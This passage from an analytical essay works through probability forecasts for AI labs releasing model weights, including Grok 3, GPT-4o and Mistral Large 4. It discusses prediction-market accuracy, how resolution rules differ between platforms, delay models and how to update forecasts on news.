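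The table covers six models, far too few to tell a good crowd from a mediocre one. Suppose some events have a 50% chance and a forecaster always says 60%. Each forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36 with equal probability, while someone who says 50% always scores 0.25. The overconfident forecaster does worse by 0.01 on average, but the gap on any single question is about 0.10 in either direction. It would take around 400 independent questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

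Easy questions also improve the scores. Anyone could have scored close to zero on GPT-3 by saying that OpenAI wouldn't release the weights. The hard questions are about models that a lab has promised to release, and only gpt-oss and Grok 3 provide evidence on those. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) might have added to that evidence, but it had only three forecasters.

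A forecaster can spot some pricing errors in a thin market before the outcome is known. If a period has ended without a release, for example, the price for that period should be zero. Anyone who finds such errors should give the market's other prices less weight too.

### Whether traders expect promised events too soon

The worst scores are mostly for events that a company had announced or that people widely expected. Traders gave better than even odds to the release of gpt-oss before June, July and August 2025, of Grok 5 by August 2026, and of Grok 3's weights by the end of June. None of these releases happened in time. Forecasters were rightly sceptical about releases that had not been promised, such as those of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

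Muse Spark 1.3 is the exception. Traders gave it a 43% chance, but Meta's developer site listed it by 26 August and the company launched it on 2 September. Meta had been releasing a new version about every four weeks, and extrapolating from that pattern would have produced a better forecast than the market's. Traders may have relied too much on announcements and too little on a lab's recent pace, but three models suggesting the first and one suggesting the second are too few to prove it.

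Traders were wrong about when OpenAI would release gpt-oss. They thought it more likely than not that the model would be out by the end of May, but it came out in August. A forecaster who kept the traders' 90% for the year but shifted the likely months later would have done well. The same adjustment would not have been enough for Grok 3, which is still closed more than five months after the period traders favoured. For a promised release, it makes sense to expect a later date than the market does, and also to lower the overall probability of release once the lab misses its date without explanation.

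The share of "will this happen by that date?" questions that end in no depends heavily on which deadlines the writers choose, so it is less useful than it might seem. The gpt-oss question had nine deadlines. The four up to August ended in no and the five from September ended in yes, so the share would have been 100% with only the earlier deadlines and zero with only the later ones. In March 2025, Manifold's *When will xAI release Grok 4?* linked to a question on whether xAI would release Grok 2's weights by April. A forecast of yes would have counted as wrong, even though xAI did release them four months later.

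Deadlines that omit the year can also mislead. In May 2026, PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* showed a 0.2% chance of a launch "by December 31". If that meant December 2026, it would contradict Manifold's 64% for August. The question was probably about December 2025, and the price was left over from a bet that had already lost.

### What the rules count as a release

Two questions with nearly the same title can have different answers because their resolution criteria differ. In the Grok 3 question, any model with the Grok 3 name counts, including Grok 3 mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The question would therefore resolve yes even if xAI released only the mini's weights. To estimate the probability of a flagship release, a forecaster would have to subtract the chance that xAI releases only the mini.

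Manifold's *Next model open sourced by OpenAI?* has much stricter rules about licences. Grok 2 would have failed them, as would Muse Spark Open.

| Rule | Grok 3 (Manifold) | OpenAI open model (Manifold) | OpenAI open model (Polymarket) | Next OpenAI model (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that count | Any with the Grok 3 name, including mini | Reasoning models, or language models at least as advanced as GPT-3 | Much the same, but no multimodal models | The first one released |
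| Restrictive licence | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Access by application or waitlist | Not allowed | A waitlist is enough | Not mentioned | Weights must be public |
| Leaked weights | Not allowed | OpenAI must release them | OpenAI must release them | Not allowed |

A release like AlphaFold 3's, in which academics had to apply for the weights, would therefore not count under the Grok 3 question but might count under the Manifold question about OpenAI. The question about models above 8 billion parameters is more precise on this point, because its terms exclude any release that involves manual screening.

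Whether leaks count matters most for the GPT-4 question. Its creator said only that people have "gotta be able to download it and run it", so stolen weights might count, although the title asks about open-sourcing. Manifold also had a question on whether GPT-4's weights would become public through either a leak or a release. The price on that question should have been at least as high, and the difference between the two prices would have been an estimate of the chance of a leak without a release.

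Polymarket's exclusion of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, could have caused a serious dispute. On 12 July 2025, Manifold traders gave OpenAI's open model an 86% chance of being able to interpret images, which would have disqualified it under Polymarket's rules. The problem never arose because gpt-oss handles only text. But a question about GPT-4o that copied those rules could only resolve to no, because GPT-4o is multimodal.

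Platforms also differ in who applies the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria, and with thousands of markets ending each month, some are bound to depend on an edge case. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. On Manifold, whoever wrote the question usually decides.

A platform can also annul a question instead of resolving it. In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users about several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the question for 2026, so the 126 forecasters got no answer for that year.

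### How Muse Spark Open would have settled a question

If someone had asked in September 2026 whether Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 by the end of the year, the answer would depend on whether the retrained Muse Spark Open counts as version 1.2.

The case for yes is fairly strong. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Alexandr Wang said in August that version 1.2 would have an open-weight version. That wording leaves room for changes. On the day of the release, the PyTorch project, which develops software for building and running models, published an announcement titled *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*. A judge who relied on a consensus of credible reporting would probably accept that.

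A strict judge would point out that Fortune (2026) had reported a plan to open the weights of version 1.2 itself. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* called the release an open-weight version of Muse Spark without giving a version number, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) presented it as a new model.

A fair price is roughly the chance of a release multiplied by the chance that the judge will count it. The table below is based on an 80% chance that Meta would publish by the deadline, and on the release taking the form it did. The middle column contains rough guesses about how a judge would rule.

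| Wording of the question | Chance that Muse Spark Open counts | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 "or any version derived from it" | 98% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, with nothing about retraining | 85% | 68% |
| Meta must use the name "Muse Spark 1.2" on the download page | 40% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned versions don't count | 15% | 12% |
| Meta must use a standard open-source licence | 3% | 2% |

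Leaving out the words about derived versions lowers the price by ten points, as large a gap as many disagreements about what Meta would do. The stricter rules change what is being forecast. Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) allows for a change of name by also counting a model "confirmed to be the same model" as the one OpenAI had announced. That would cover a simple renaming, but a judge could still question whether a model is the same after more training.

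The calculation also works in reverse. If a question about Muse Spark 1.2 had no rule on retraining and traded at 68%, a forecaster who thought the judge was 85% likely to accept a retrained version could divide 68% by 85% and infer that traders gave the release itself an 80% chance. This assumes that traders accounted for the missing rule, but with 12 traders and a few hundred mana at stake, they may not have read the rules.

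## Three worked forecasts: Grok 3, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 4

xAI promised to publish Grok 3 and is late, OpenAI has promised nothing about GPT-4o, and Mistral promised Large 4 and has already published it. Each case needs a different calculation. The forecasts for Grok 3 and GPT-4o are dated 6 December 2026. The one for Large 4 uses only what outsiders knew on 15 October, two weeks before the release, so that it can be scored against the outcome. All three use the broad definition of a release, which accepts any licence and counts retrained versions.

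### Grok 3 by 31 March 2027

Grok 3's weights still appear to be closed. By 6 December 2026, 470 days had passed since Musk's promise of 23 August 2025. The deadline is 115 days later, on day 585.

The never-release formula has two inputs. The first is the chance that xAI would ever keep the promise, judged on the day Musk made it. The second is a distribution of delays for the promises that labs keep.

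A reasonable figure for the chance is 85%. xAI and Meta kept all three of their other promises that named a closed flagship, which gives 80% under Laplace's rule. Adding the four models that labs promised before or around launch makes it seven out of seven, or 89%. Grok 3 has to stay out of this count because the formula already lowers the forecast for every day that xAI has been silent. Counting it as a broken promise too would lower the forecast twice for the same silence.

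Suppose that half of all kept promises of this kind are fulfilled within six months, as Musk said this one would be, and that the waits are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but are occasionally very long. A spread (sigma) of 0.7 then puts about two-thirds of the releases between three months and a year after the promise. It also makes 27% of them more than 98 days late, the longest delay in the table of kept promises, so the assumption is fairly generous to xAI.

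Six months is 182.6 days. The fraction of kept promises that a lab would have fulfilled by day 470 comes from

ln(470 / 182.6) / 0.7 = 1.35,

and 91.2% of a bell curve lies below 1.35 standard deviations. The same sum for day 585 gives 1.66 and 95.2%. Putting these into the formula,

P(release by 31 March) = 0.85 × (0.952 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.85 × 0.912) = 0.034 / 0.225 = 15%.

Replacing 0.952 with 1 gives a 33% chance that xAI ever publishes the model. The same inputs give a 4% chance by the end of 2026, 22% by the end of June 2027 and 28% by the end of 2027.

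The forecast for Grok 3 is low almost entirely because of xAI's silence. On the day of the promise, the formula would have given an 81% chance of a release by 31 March 2027. Six months later, in February 2026, when the promised date had just passed, it would still have given 67%. Forecasters had little reason to give up on Grok 3 at that point, but by December they do.

None of the three inputs is well established, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

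| Inputs | Ever released | Released by 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% kept, median 6 months, sigma 0.7 | 33% | 15% |
| 50% kept | 8% | 4% |
| 75% kept | 21% | 10% |
| 95% kept | 63% | 29% |
| Median 4 months | 13% | 7% |
| Median 9 months | 56% | 20% |
| Sigma 0.5 | 14% | 9% |
| Sigma 1.0 | 49% | 14% |

The forecast depends most on the initial probability that Musk would keep his promise. Starting at 95% roughly doubles the main forecast, and starting at 50% cuts it to about a quarter. Changing the median as well widens the range further. A probability of 75% with a median of four months gives 4%, and 95% with a median of nine months gives 30%.

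A wider spread raises the chance that Grok 3 is ever released from 33% to 49%, because very late releases become more common. It slightly lowers the chance for March, because those late releases are scattered over several years. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about whether Musk will eventually keep his word and still agree about the next four months.

The formula does not account for xAI's decision to stop selling Grok 3 to developers on 15 May 2026. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company withdrew the original Grok 4 on the same day and now answers requests for Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. xAI therefore no longer has developer sales of Grok 3 to protect, which removes a reason to keep the model closed. But it has not released the weights in the 205 days since, so protecting those sales was probably not the reason for the delay.

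Grok 5 might also arrive before the deadline. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that on 10 November Musk predicted Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", which would be January or February. xAI published Grok 2 about six weeks after launching a model two generations newer, and Grok 5 is two generations newer than Grok 3. But xAI has never explained the delay or set a new date, and its staff have audit deadlines in December and January.

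These considerations are weak and roughly balanced, so the forecast stays at 15%. It would be a percentage point or two higher for a question that also accepts Grok 3 mini, as Manifold's does.

### GPT-4o by the end of 2027

OpenAI is not known to have released GPT-4o's weights or to have said that it might. Because there is no promised release date to measure from, the forecast starts with how long OpenAI has gone without releasing the weights of any old flagship model.

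OpenAI has had one to open since March 2023, 3.73 years before the forecast. The end of 2027 is 1.07 years away. The time-based version of Laplace's rule gives

1.07 / (3.73 + 1.07) = 22%

for the release of at least one old flagship by then.

Choosing a different start date changes the answer a good deal. Counting from the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 gives 13%, and counting from August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, gives 45%. The 45% is far too high because it is based on a record hardly longer than the period the forecast covers. March 2023 is the most natural start date because the event in question first became possible then.

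The 22% is too high for GPT-4o alone because it covers any of OpenAI's old flagships. OpenAI could instead open GPT-3 or GPT-4, and arguably GPT-5 now that GPT-6 is out. Giving GPT-4o a third of the 22% seems fair, since it is the one people ask for.

The rule also assumes that OpenAI will open an old flagship eventually, but the company may well have no intention of doing so. Suppose there is a 40% chance that OpenAI is a company that would ever do it. This is a judgement, and probably a kind one. The forecast is then

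22% × 1/3 × 0.4 = 3%.

| Inputs | GPT-4o released by end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Clock from March 2023, one-third share, 40% willing | 3.0% |
| Clock from November 2019 | 1.7% |
| One-quarter share | 2.2% |
| One-half share | 4.5% |
| 20% willing | 1.5% |
| 80% willing | 5.9% |
| One-half share and 80% willing | 8.9% |

Even the most favourable row stays below 10%. The main figure also matches the 3% that Manifold's traders gave GPT-4 for 2025.

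The users' campaign and the end of developer access are both reasons to raise the forecast. Forecasters usually add such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a sign is if a release is coming than if it isn't. They convert the probability to odds (a 3% chance is 3 to 97, or about 0.031), multiply the odds by the ratio and convert the result back to a probability.

The campaign warrants a ratio of about 1.2. Public pressure can work quickly. Google DeepMind promised AlphaFold 3's weights within days of the scientists' open letter, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days of the first complaints. But by 6 December, OpenAI had not answered the request for archival weights after 60 days, or the coalition's earlier request after more than four months. A company that meant to agree would probably have responded by now.

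The end of developer access in January 2027 deserves even less, perhaps 1.1. Companies routinely retire models, and xAI's retirement of Grok 3 in May did not lead to a release, even though its owner had promised the weights. The January date is already public, so a forecaster who includes it now shouldn't raise the forecast again when it arrives.

Together, the two ratios raise the odds from 0.031 to 0.041, and the probability from 3% to 4%. The lawsuits over GPT-4o make a release less likely, and a ratio of 0.75 for them brings the forecast back to 3%.

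All three ratios are guesses, but only very different ones would change the forecast much. Even if the campaign were four times as likely when OpenAI was about to publish the weights as when it wasn't, the forecast would be only about 10%. A promise from OpenAI would change the forecast far more than another few thousand signatures would.

### Mistral Large 4 by the end of October 2026

Anyone compiling a list of models in mid-October would have had to classify Mistral Large 4 as proprietary, because customers could use it only through Mistral's servers. That label was accurate that day but a very poor predictor of the model's status over the next two weeks.

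Mistral had promised the weights when it opened the preview on 6 October, but sources differ by four days on when they were due, and the difference turned out to matter. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the announcement said they would come by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, and Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* both gave 27 October.

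Suppose the question on 15 October was whether the weights would be out by the end of the month. In the two closest earlier cases, a lab had launched a hosted model with a date for the weights already set. Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 on schedule. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* recounts that Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the last day it had allowed itself, while White House officials were accusing it of copying an Anthropic model and using restricted chips. Since both labs met their dates, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the weights would be out by the end of the month.

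Mistral's own record justified a higher probability than that. The company had published the weights of Large 2, Large 3 and Medium 3.5, and in March 2026 it announced Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence (Mistral, 2026). It had kept Medium 3 and the first Large closed, but is not known to have promised to release the weights of either.

Mistral also had strong reasons to go through with this release. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that some customers couldn't get enough access to closed models to defend themselves against hackers. His colleague Pierre Stock said that once copies of the weights were all over the internet, it would be much harder for anyone to cut customers off. Mistral was selling independence from suppliers, and backing out late would have undercut that pitch.

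Mistral's record gave one reason for caution about timing. In May 2025, in a note at the bottom of another announcement, the company hinted that it would soon open something "large", which it was working on "over the next few weeks" (Willison, 2025). The next Large model came out 209 days later. But the hint was about an unfinished model, whereas developers were already using Large 4.

A ratio of 3 for Mistral's habits and motives seems reasonable, though it is a judgement. It turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, or 90%. The date of the promise doesn't raise the odds further, because both comparison cases also had a date.

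A forecast for release by 27 October should have been lower, because Mistral was still training and testing the model and a delay of a few days was plausible. If three-quarters of the timely releases came by the 27th, the chance of release by that date was 68%.

The weights came out on 29 October. Mistral announced them that day, and merve (2026), in *Welcome Le Chonk*, introduced them on Hugging Face.

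| Ratio for Mistral's record | Forecast for 31 October | Brier score | Forecast for 27 October | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 75% | 0.06 | 56% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.01 | 68% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.001 | 73% | 0.53 |

The same reasoning about the same release scores very well against one deadline and worse than a coin toss against the other. More confidence in Mistral improved the first score and worsened the second. Anyone who does this calculation in December already knows the outcome, so the good score doesn't prove skill. The columns would have differed even without that hindsight, because the difference came from which date the question's author copied down.

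Other wordings could have reversed the answer. The licence is a modified MIT licence, and according to news.at, a company that wants to offer the model to others as a service needs separate permission. A question that required a standard open-source licence would have resolved as no. Mistral had also improved the model since the preview, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. It kept the name, so few judges would have refused to count the published version. Journal du Net had reported on 6 October that training would continue, so a careful forecaster could have asked in advance whether an improved version would count.

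### Updating on news

Some news will probably arrive before a deadline that is months away, so the table shows how each of five signs, appearing alone, would change the 15% forecast for Grok 3. The second column gives the chance of seeing the sign if xAI is going to publish the weights by 31 March, and the third gives the chance if it isn't. The new odds are the starting odds of 15 to 85, or 0.18, multiplied by the ratio of the second column to the third.

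| Sign | If a release is coming | If not | Ratio | New forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty repository on an account of the lab or its staff | 30% | 1% | 30 | 84% | Judgement, with gpt-oss as an example |
| Company post with a date | 60% | 3% | 20 | 78% | Judgement, supported by several kept dates |
| Code support in software for running models | 30% | 2% | 15 | 73% | Judgement |
| Successor's launch | 70% | 35% | 2 | 26% | Judgement, based on Grok 2 |
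| Executive's casual reply | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 21% | Judgement, based on one reply |

None of these ratios is measured. We can calculate only one ratio of this kind from the record, for a promise that names the model. xAI and Meta had promised to open all three of the flagships they later opened and one of the five they have kept closed, so the ratio is 100% divided by 20%, or 5. We can't apply it to Grok 3 because that forecast already starts from the promise.

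**An empty repository** can reveal a release early, because a lab has to create the page before it can upload the files. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of pages named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. The pages had been deleted by the time of the article, but a configuration file had also leaked. The names and sizes were correct. OpenAI joked about the leak at the launch, with a sample question to the model about details that had come out "in the last couple days".

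A page called Grok 3 should not change the forecast if a stranger posted it, because anyone can create a page with that name. Pages from the developer's own account also give little warning. If they appear only days before a release, the lack of one in December is almost no evidence about whether a release will come in March, though the lack of one on 30 March would be stronger evidence against it.

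People run large models with shared programs such as SGLang, whose developers must add code for each new model design. xAI's instructions for Grok 2, for example, call for SGLang version 0.5.1 or later. If support for a model's design appears while its weights are still private, somebody is probably preparing for a release.

However, labs can keep code support quiet until the last moment. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library added Large 4 in a version dated 29 October, the day the weights came out, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes*. Anyone waiting for that sign would have had no warning. Early code support is therefore good evidence that a release is coming, but its absence is poor evidence against one.

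Baidu, Moonshot and Mistral all named a release date in a company post and published on it or within days. The ratio for such a post about Grok 3 is only 20 because its owner has already missed one date and could miss another. The same post from OpenAI about GPT-4o would deserve a much higher ratio, because OpenAI would be very unlikely to announce a date for an old flagship and then not publish it. If the chance of that were 0.2% instead of 3%, the ratio would be 300, and the post would raise the forecast for GPT-4o from 3% to 90%. The ratio depends on which lab makes the post, so one lab's ratio can't simply be applied to another.

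Musk's casual "Yes" about Grok 3 in February has not led to a release of the weights. LatestLY rated its own article on the reply five out of five for trustworthiness, but that rating could only be evidence that Musk gave the reply, not that a release would follow. A second "Yes" would be even weaker evidence of a release than the first.

The launch of a successor gives a lab something better to sell, and xAI may be waiting for Grok 5 before it releases Grok 3's weights. But the forecast already includes the chance of a launch. The figures in the table imply about a 40% chance that Grok 5 launches early enough to matter, say by mid-February. The forecast rises to 26% if it does and, leaving aside the time that has passed, falls to 8% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average to the original 15%. Raising the forecast now because Grok 5 is expected, and again when it launches,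 would count the launch twice.

Signs that share a cause need similar care. The same engineers create the repository and add code support when they prepare a release. Multiplying the two signs' ratios, 30 and 15, as if they were independent would raise the forecast for Grok 3 from 15% to 99%. Once the repository has appeared, code support might warrant a ratio of only 2, which gives 91%.

### A procedure for other models

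1. Write down the model, the deadline, what counts as a release and who decides. Then check the lab's own pages, in case the weights are already out.
2. Look for a promise that names the model, and copy its exact words and date from the original.
3. If there is a promise, estimate the chance of its being kept from other promises, choose a median delay and a spread, and apply the never-release formula to the days that have passed.
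4. If there is no promise, apply the time-based Laplace rule to the lab's years without opening an old flagship. Multiply by the named model's share and by the chance that the lab would ever open one.
5. Change each input in turn, and report the range with the forecast.
6. Multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for any evidence the starting figure leaves out. Count related signs once, and mark the ratios that are guesses.
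7. If the rules are unclear, multiply by the chance that the judge will count the likely form of the release.
8. Record the forecast with its date. Recalculate when news arrives or a promised date passes, and score it at the deadline.
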